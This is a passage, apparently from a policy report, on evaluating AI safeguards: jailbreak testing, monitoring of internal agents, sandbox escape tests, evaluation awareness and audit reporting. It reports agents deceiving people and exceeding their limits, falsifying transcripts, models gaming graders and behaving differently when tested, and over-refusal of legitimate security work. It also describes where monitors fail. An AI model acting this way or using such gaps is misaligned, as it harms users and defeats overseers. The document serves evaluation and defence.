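The 2026 results are for cybersecurity, where testers still got past safeguards quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak for GPT-5.5 also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. The six-hour figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) and may refer to the same test. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI's jailbreaks allowed long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not appear to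 reduce the model's skills. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. The biology and cybersecurity times can't be read as a single trend because the targets and the testers' access differed.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, the attacker mainly needs computing power. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6, far more than most criminals could afford, but such searches tend to get cheaper. Evaluators should therefore record computing costs as well as hours of work.

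OpenAI reports a much better result for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Four private red-teaming organisations, which could see some of the safeguards' decisions, found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and preserved the model's skills. However, the outside jailbreak results OpenAI gives come only from these four and SecureBio. They don't show how long Astra's safeguards would withstand attacks by UK AISI, which broke GPT-5.6's in every round.

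The American evidence on misuse safeguards is thinner. Many of CAISI's evaluations examine what models can do with safeguards reduced or removed, and its work on ChatGPT Agent concerned outsiders hijacking a user's agent rather than users asking for forbidden help. That work is still relevant to misuse testing because it shows why evaluators should attack the complete product. CAISI also found flaws that the developer's engineers had seen and dismissed.

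Both institutes have moved towards repeated testing. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch. UK AISI has also started to examine safeguards for models that anyone can download. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous data before training worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo the protection.

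### Where misuse tests go wrong

Many tests use a fixed set of prompts, which is easy to run and makes it easy to compare models. OpenAI used one to test Astra without its filters and monitors. Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks in one high-risk biology category (95% confidence interval: 95.6% to 98.7%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%. But OpenAI had built the set from attacks designed to break its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly, and the gap exaggerates the improvement. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's score more credible. Even so, a fixed set covers only known attacks, so it works best as a quick check that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness.

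Weak testers are a more serious problem, because they make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring red-teamers with a record of evading safeguards, paying them large sums for success and ensuring they own no shares in the company. The testers should have at least the resources and information of a novice attacker. A team also needs expertise in the subject, because a skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology may not notice that the model has omitted a crucial step or got it wrong.

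A refusal rate doesn't measure how dangerous a model's answers are. Two models that each answer 10 of 100 dangerous questions have the same refusal rate, even if one only repeats textbook material and the other supplies the detail that an amateur was missing. SecureBio, which tests whether models refuse harmful biology requests, noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers the model did give could vary substantially in risk. Its test also counts "soft" refusals, in which the model replies without really answering.

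A developer can raise its refusal rate by blocking more of everything, so every test needs harmless requests too. In SecureBio's test, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. If a hypothetical service received a million biology questions and 100 of them were dangerous, a safeguard with Astra's rates would block about 83 dangerous questions and 47,000 harmless ones, though ordinary questions may cause fewer false alarms than SecureBio's. Preventing a pandemic may justify that many wrongful refusals, but the person who approves the release should know about them.

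Safeguards can weaken security when they block legitimate work. Security staff often need a demonstration that a software flaw is exploitable before they decide how urgently to fix it. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks. Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's version for vetted defenders, raised this to 92%, while Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. Vetted access lets the developer keep strict filters for the public without shutting out defenders. It also gives attackers a reason to steal or fake a vetted identity, so the evaluator should attack the identity checks as thoroughly as the filters.

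## Testing safeguards on AI used inside the developer

Staff at an AI company give internal agents tasks, passwords and computing power, and may leave them running for hours. These agents don't have to get past a public filter. An evaluator of their safeguards checks whether monitoring covers the activity that could do serious harm, whether it flags harmful actions, and whether people review the flags in time. If monitoring and review fail, the damage depends on what the agents have permission to do. The evaluator also examines the training meant to make the agents behave, because monitoring matters less if they rarely try anything harmful.

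### An example: catching 54% of harmful actions

Suppose a developer's agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions, such as deleting another team's data or using a password that nobody gave them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Stage | Rate | Harmful actions that get this far | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the session | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| The monitor flags the action | 80% | 720 | 180 |
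| Staff review the flag in time to prevent harm | 75% | 540 | 180 |

The developer catches 54% of the 1,000 harmful actions (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75) and misses 460. Someone who knew only the monitor's 80% detection rate would have expected 200 misses.

Multiplying the rates for each stage works only if the developer measures each rate on the actions that reach that stage. For example, if agents do most of their riskiest work overnight, staff may review 75% of all flags in time but a smaller share of the correct ones.

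Repeated misbehaviour is easier to catch, but only in sessions the monitor covers. In those sessions, staff have a 60% chance (0.80 × 0.75) of catching each action and, if those chances are independent, a 94% chance of catching at least one of three. Because the monitor covers 90% of sessions, the overall chance of catching at least one of three actions in the same session is about 84% (0.90 × 0.936). Further misbehaviour in that session can't raise the chance above 90%.

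### Which missing evidence matters most

An evaluator rarely knows all three rates at the start. The next table varies one rate at a time, over a range the evaluator might think possible before seeing any records, and keeps the other two unchanged.

| Unknown rate | Possible range | Share of harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80–99% | 48–59% |
| Detection | 50–90% | 34–61% |
| Timely review | 25–95% | 18–68% |

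Evidence about whether flags are reviewed in time would change the 54% figure most. The range for review is wide because developers seem to know least about that stage. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has published catch rates above 80% for its monitoring but has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarises the flags and people review them. The missing evidence is fairly easy to collect. An evaluator needs to know when the monitor raised each flag, when somebody read it and when the harm would have been complete. Review might have to happen within seconds if an agent is deleting a database, but within a week if it is slowly spoiling a research project.

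The coverage row requires an estimate of the share of *harmful actions* that the developer's monitor covers. Traffic is easier to count, but the share of traffic monitored can be very misleading. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, yet its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the evaluations that led to the July incident. The developer in the example would catch 30% of harmful actions if half of them happened in a tiny unmonitored share of traffic, and none if all of them did. An evaluator who receives only a traffic figure should first find out what the unmonitored agents were doing.

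### Measuring coverage, detection and review

To measure coverage, an evaluator can run harmless test sessions of every kind the company uses, including evaluation runs and agents that other agents have started, and check which sessions appear in the monitor's records. Strong monitors are expensive, so developers often use cheap ones widely and save the strong ones for risky work. The evaluator should check that the rules for sorting sessions send the riskiest agents to the strong monitors.

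Even monitored sessions can leave incomplete or false records. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had falsified some of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts the two organizations reviewed. A reviewer who trusted those transcripts could have cleared an agent that had misbehaved. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

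Detection is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of real harmful actions to compare with the flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are realistic, but somebody noticed every one of them, so they probably include too many easy cases. Simulated attacks can be as subtle as the tester can make them, though a real agent may try something the tester didn't think of. An audit of ordinary traffic can reveal harmful actions that the monitor missed, but finding rare ones takes a lot of reading.

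Detection also depends on what the monitor can see. METR found that letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%. In the example, losing access to the reasoning would cut the overall figure from 54% to about 35%.

The advantage of monitoring a model's written reasoning may not last. OpenAI's Astra can do more without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 could, and has more control over what it writes. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. Because of a technical error, Anthropic based rewards partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to write reasoning that looked good. A monitor may therefore catch less of a new model's misbehavior than tests on the previous model suggest.

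The more false alarms a monitor raises, the harder it is for staff to review every flag in time. Suppose agents run 100,000 sessions a day, ten of which contain a harmful action, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff then receive about 1,000 false alarms a day and seven or eight real ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 21 people a full working day. The developer might do better with a less sensitive monitor. If detection fell from 80% to 60% but staff could then review every flag in time, the developer would still catch 0.90 × 0.60 × 1.00 = 54% of harmful actions, with far less work. An evaluator who looked only at detection would think the safeguard had become worse.

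Software often filters the flags before a person sees them, and each filter can discard real cases. If four filters each pass on 95% of the real cases they receive, only 81% reach a person. Anthropic has said it occasionally updates its filters without checking how this affects the share of harmful actions they catch. An evaluator can check whether the filters discard real cases by having someone review a sample of the discarded flags.

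METR's March 2026 exercise found gaps in Anthropic's agent monitoring, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. In October, Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reported that METR had found gaps at OpenAI too. OpenAI says it has patched all the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

### Limiting the damage with permissions

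Permissions determine what an agent can do when the monitoring fails. An agent fixing a website's layout doesn't need access to model weights, payroll records or a thousand processors. The evaluator compares what each agent can access with what its task requires, and looks for passwords and access keys that would let it access more.

The evaluator should also test the limits in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest instructing a capable model to try to escape from a working sandbox, then recording whether it succeeds and how long any escape goes unnoticed. Other tests could show whether an agent can obtain computing power that nobody assigned to it, which it would need to keep running without permission. These tests need their own containment because a model that succeeds will have actually escaped the sandbox.

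In the example, monitoring missed 460 harmful actions. If permissions blocked 90% of those, 46 would do damage. But an agent skilled enough to avoid the monitor may also be better at getting around its permissions. If permissions blocked only half, 230 would. The evaluator should therefore test permissions against the kinds of actions that the monitor missed.

Companies apply these limits differently. Anthropic has reported that it sandboxes only some of its internal agents, while OpenAI requires isolation for any work that runs model-written code. Google describes software that checks each proposed action against set rules and allows it, blocks it or asks a person to confirm. Strict limits slow people down, so staff ask for exceptions, and a temporary exception can easily become permanent. An evaluator may learn more from records of who approved each exception, and whether anyone later withdrew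 it, than from the written policy. As of September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested permissions and security controls in this way.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, so its work didn't depend on a launch date and included models that might never be released.

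METR examined whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

**Means.** METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, such as recreating some complex programs without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need in order to last.

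To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public reports, from the companies and from its own tests. It rated how far each agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and to benchmarks of models' inclinations. That seems wise, since a model may recognise such a test, but it meant METR had to rely on incidents that somebody had noticed.

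The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors that read their reasoning were likely to work. Real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. This is reassuring only if the company knows it should investigate. OpenAI's staff did not know this when they saw the early signs of the July incident.

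The report has other limits. It covers four weeks in early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. The companies supplied much of the evidence and could withdraw from the exercise without explanation. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a reader can't tell whose monitoring was weakest. The report is therefore more useful for judging the state of the industry than for deciding whether one company's safeguards are adequate. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

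### Assessing alignment training across checkpoints

Developers train a model in stages, and a later stage can undo the effects of an earlier one. The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model for safety and then for performance alone, and the second stage eroded the model's alignment. Testing the model only between the two stages would have missed this.

Testing only the finished model can miss bad behaviour that appears during training and then disappears from view. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator runs the same tests on five successive checkpoints and finds that the model deceives its grader in 1%, 4%, 12%, 2% and 1% of tests. The last checkpoint looks as good as the first, but the fall from 12% to 2% could mean either that training removed the tendency or that the model learned to hide it.

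Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains when the second possibility is most worrying. A scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Evaluators may have a better chance of catching a model partway through training, when it may not yet meet both conditions. Apollo is very uncertain about this, and accepts that a model could start scheming without ever showing it.

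To find out what caused the fall in the example, the evaluator needs the training data that the developer used between the third and fourth checkpoints, and a record of what staff did when they noticed the deception. If staff repaired a faulty grader, went back to a checkpoint from before the problem and trained again, the model may never have learned to deceive. If they instead trained the model on examples of more innocent-looking reasoning, they may have taught it to sound honest. Nobody yet knows how much repair of either kind is safe, and Apollo Research warns that even reasonable repairs can together train a model to hide its problems if staff keep making changes until the warning signs disappear.

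Training data is among a developer's most valuable secrets, so Apollo suggests starting with a small sample. The developer could choose two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, and share only the data used in training between them. It could also run the evaluator's tests itself and send back the results, although an evaluator with direct access to the checkpoints could investigate unexpected results. This work can happen during training, so it need not delay a release.

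Some failures appear only when people use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use, which is important because a model can easily improve on a test without improving at anything else.

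### When a model recognises the test

Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they are being tested, a visible sign of evaluation awareness. Charnock and colleagues report that the share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 did this rose from 2% to more than 20% during one period of training meant to improve its abilities. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that think about what "the grader wants" and search for the file containing the scoring program.

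A short calculation shows how this can make a good score uninformative. Suppose that, before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. A well-behaved model passes the test 95% of the time. A misaligned model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but behaves well and passes 95% of the time if it does. (The numbers are invented.)

| How often a misaligned model recognises the test | How often it passes | Chance that a model which passes is misaligned |
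|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2% |
| Half the time | 57.5% | 6% |
| Always | 95% | 10% |

In the last row, the evaluator has learned nothing from the pass, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a finite set of behavioural tests can't distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. The argument applies even without deliberate deception, because a model may have learned habits that depend on some feature that tests share and real work lacks, and its test results would look the same.

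In experiments described by The Decoder, a model took more covert actions when researchers removed signs of test awareness from its reasoning, and fewer when they added them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Withholding the assessment was more useful to readers than publishing a high score with a warning in a footnote.

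More recent results show that awareness of being evaluated can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its score substantially, upwards if the stated purpose was correct and downwards if it was wrong.

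Whether a model detects that it is being tested may matter less than what it infers the tester wants. High scores still aren't safe to trust, because a model that correctly infers a test's purpose can score better than its ordinary behaviour justifies.

### Allowing for evaluation awareness

The simplest precaution is to read the model's reasoning and report how often it mentions a test and what purpose it gives for the test. This takes little effort, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. A low rate of mentions is therefore only limited evidence that the model rarely recognises tests, particularly if training has discouraged it from discussing them.

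An evaluator with access to a model's internals can try to suppress the signals associated with being tested and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with one of its Claude models, according to a system card passage reproduced in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread. Suppressing one such signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less often. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, which is an important comparison because any interference with a model's internals might make it behave strangely. But the method finds only the signals that researchers know how to look for. Outsiders may not be able to use it at all, since *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says they currently lack the access and time for rigorous tests.

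Another approach is to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take real conversations, remove identifying details and test how a new model responds. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The method works less well for rare disasters, which may not appear in any past conversation, and for agents, because the tester has to imitate every tool and file the agent expects. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for the conversations, which are private.

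Evaluators can also check whether their tests would detect a model they know is bad. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus model was strongly inclined to seek rewards and readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it. A clean score from the same evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the next model isn't severely misaligned.

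None of these methods is enough alone, so developers combine them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which people look for bad behaviour. Records of real work are especially valuable because the model is less likely to treat the work as a test, and because evaluators can compare the records with test scores, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the model behaves differently in tests and real work, the evaluator should report the gap and give more weight to the real work, though the monitor may have missed some of what happened there.

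Outsiders are only beginning to check developers' alignment evaluations from inside a company. Transluce planned to use its pilot at OpenAI to examine how well the company's evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

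## Reporting the findings and acting on them

A report on a safeguard should give the developer enough detail to fix the weaknesses the evaluator found, and give people outside the company enough to judge whether the developer's claim about the safeguard still holds. Some of the detail that helps the developer would also help an attacker or a competitor. The evaluator and developer should therefore agree on publication terms before testing begins, when neither knows the results.

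### What a usable report contains

The table lists eight parts of a usable report. In the invented example, an evaluator has tested a monitor meant to catch coding agents switching off their own logging.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In every agent session, including test runs, the monitor misses no more than 2 in 100 attempts |
| Access | The live monitor and 30 days of its logs |
| Methods | 100 planted attempts, by two testers who had read the monitor's instructions |
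| Results | 9 missed, including 7 of the 20 in sessions that another agent had started |
| Not tested | Sessions on the training cluster, and agents that write down no reasoning |
| Confidence | High that the claim is false, low about how often the monitor misses real attempts |
| Conflicts | One of the evaluator's donors owns shares in the developer |
| Redactions | The developer removed the monitor's instructions, which doesn't affect the conclusion |

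The "not tested" row is the easiest to leave out, because an area nobody tested has no numbers to report. Without that row, a reader might assume that the result also applies to the training cluster.

The access row can be short and still be informative. In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) stated that it relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days, and Anthropic could edit the text. Readers can tell from this that METR mostly interpreted the company's figures and might not have noticed an error in them.

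Evaluators who report a conflict of interest should explain what they did about it. During METR's work on AI research at Anthropic, one team member had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

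A report should also say separately whether the developer's conclusion is true and whether the developer has shown it to be true. If it says only that the evaluator agrees with the conclusion, readers won't learn about flaws in the developer's evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it did so because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. If METR had considered only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

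The developer should see a draft because evaluators make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. Publishing what changed is one way to protect the conclusions. METR did this for its February review, with an appendix on the differences between its two versions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

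Two reports can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the company. At the lower levels, they can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The third column applies the levels to the invented monitor.

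| Level | What changes | What a reader could conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on company information | The monitor catches a certain share of planted attempts, if the company supplied the real monitor and accurate records | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company | The monitor also covers the right sessions and staff act on its flags, unless the company has misled the auditors | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
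| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | The same, with fewer ways for the company to have misled them | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | The company isn't hiding a group of unmonitored agents | Not yet feasible |

A level describes the audit, not the safeguard. If an AAL-2 audit finds that a monitor is useless, readers should be more confident in that finding than if it came from an AAL-1 audit. A developer could easily advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety grade, so the report should state the level and the finding in the same sentence.

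The last two rows matter even though nobody can yet carry out such audits. Until someone can, every report depends partly on the developer's honesty, and a good report lists what the evaluator took on trust.

### Who controls publication

Publication terms vary widely, even for the same evaluator.

| Work | What the company could do | What the evaluator could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently before approving the use of any | Publish without the companies' approval | Published, with minor edits after the companies saw a draft |
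| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Disclose the veto right | No veto or redactions, and no changed conclusions |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that it did so, and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
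| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redactions, and decide whether to attest to what staff say | Explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly | Still under way in early December |

Companies that withdraw from a study without public disclosure can distort a report on a whole industry. Suppose six companies join, and two leave after learning that their monitoring looks poor. Readers see four companies with decent monitoring and don't know that the worst two are missing. METR disclosed that companies in its May pilot could withdraw this way, and acknowledged that it had designed the pilot partly to preserve its working relationships with them.

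Those relationships also affected smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and mentioned them only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This is reasonable editing, but readers can't check how METR applied the standard. Even so, the companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements.

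A company's power to veto reports can affect what the public knows, even if the company never uses it on the reports that people read. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes, mostly to wording, after Anthropic saw their October review. This is good evidence about that review, but it doesn't show whether a harsher one would have been published, because outsiders wouldn't see a vetoed review.

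Announcing the work at the start helps with both problems, because people will then notice if no report appears. Before starting its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce announced the project and described what it planned to assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under. Apollo Research also announced its pilot in advance.

EconoTimes reports that researchers at Nightingale think Apollo's restricted access may prevent a definitive finding. If it does, Apollo should say what evidence was missing, because many readers would take it as good news if Apollo wrote only that it found no sign of subversion.

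### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment shows how redaction affects a report. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping to build AI. Faster progress leaves less time to test safeguards before the next model arrives.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

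Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have results that software can grade, so the estimate may not hold for messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had climbed this index at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. One possible reason for the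 gap is that the older scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, which would make the later rise look too steep.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Anthropic's staff did not agree on this share. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training run.

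In its public risk report for August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just under a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

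The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only someone who had seen both versions could have discovered this, which is a good reason to give evaluators the private one.

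The two organisations were closer on the danger, apart from METR's doubt about whether the July models had stayed below the early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

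METR had anticipated part of this problem. One of its criticisms of the February report was that Anthropic considered the full automation of research but overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then.

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. An evaluator should always report a dropped check like this, because readers wouldn't otherwise know it had been planned.

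Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis and see how much the answer changes under different assumptions. They can also see why the unreleased models matter. Mowshowitz points out that progress might look steady apart from a single jump when Mythos arrived if only the public models are considered, but that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included.

Other conclusions can't be checked from outside. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, which is perhaps the most worrying finding in the report, but Anthropic redacted the details. That conclusion and the 80% figure are best read as the opinion of informed experts. The benchmark estimate deserves more weight because outsiders can look for mistakes in it.

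### Weighing secrecy against evidence

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because if rapid acceleration is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could add to the danger. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and Bot Mutiny notes METR's concern that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

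Even people who want evidence published accept some limits. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the investigators of the Hugging Face incident explained their methods in an appendix but did not share their prompts or code. Such omissions do little damage because readers can still follow how the evidence led to the conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and marks any redaction that matters to the conclusions. Findings shouldn't be redacted because they are unfavourable. One way to test a proposed redaction is to ask whether the company would still want it if the result were favourable. For example, a developer that advertises how many attacks its monitor catches has little basis for keeping the number it misses confidential.

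Evaluators can often publish a less precise version of a finding instead of withholding it entirely. Suppose a monitor misses agents that hide commands inside image files. The public report could state that the monitor missed between a quarter and a half of one class of attempts, that the method is secret until the developer repairs the monitor, and that the finding is important to the conclusion. The full description could follow after the repair. Delaying publication wouldn't work for commercial secrets that stay valuable for years, so the evaluator needs to report those details to a smaller audience than the public.

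Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. A second evaluator could also read the withheld evidence and report whether it supports the first one's conclusion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full text of METR's November assessment and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but if only the company and the evaluator read the evidence, no one can catch an evaluator who misread it.

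The timing of disclosure also matters. Readers of the public August report had to wait until November to learn what the private version contained. If AI is speeding up AI research, a model may help build its successor during those three months. Information about the pace of progress therefore loses much of its value if it comes out late, and even a six-month redaction may be too long.

### From a finding to a repair

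Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer make one senior employee who is responsible for safety formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Otherwise, each team can assume that another is dealing with the problem.

In the monitoring example, the evaluator found that 7 of the 9 missed attempts were in sessions started by another agent. The responsible person might first stop agents from starting other agents, which is inconvenient but takes an hour to do, and give the monitoring team two weeks to extend its coverage. The temporary restriction should stay until the evaluator has retested the monitor, because the monitor may still miss these attempts after the team declares the work finished.

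The developer should also respond publicly. Charnock and colleagues want it to publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and then report its progress periodically. It should be free to reject a recommendation, since evaluators sometimes propose expensive fixes for small risks, but it should give its reasons. The evaluator's next report can then list the recommendations still open. For continuous assessments, Charnock and colleagues want a detailed report at least every quarter.

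Some responses to a review change the documents more than the evidence behind them. After METR criticised the February risk report, Anthropic planned revisions, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. In this updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR also recommended that readers use its original review, which covered the report as METR first received it. Keeping both versions available lets readers see what the company did and did not change in response to criticism.

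### Testing the repair

The evaluator, not the team that made the repair, should decide whether a finding is closed. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified OpenAI's monitoring patches. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word that the patches work.

The number of tests needed after a repair depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. In the example, the monitor missed 9 of 100 planted attempts overall and 7 of 20 in sessions started by another agent. Suppose the evaluator makes 20 new attempts after the repair and the monitor catches them all.

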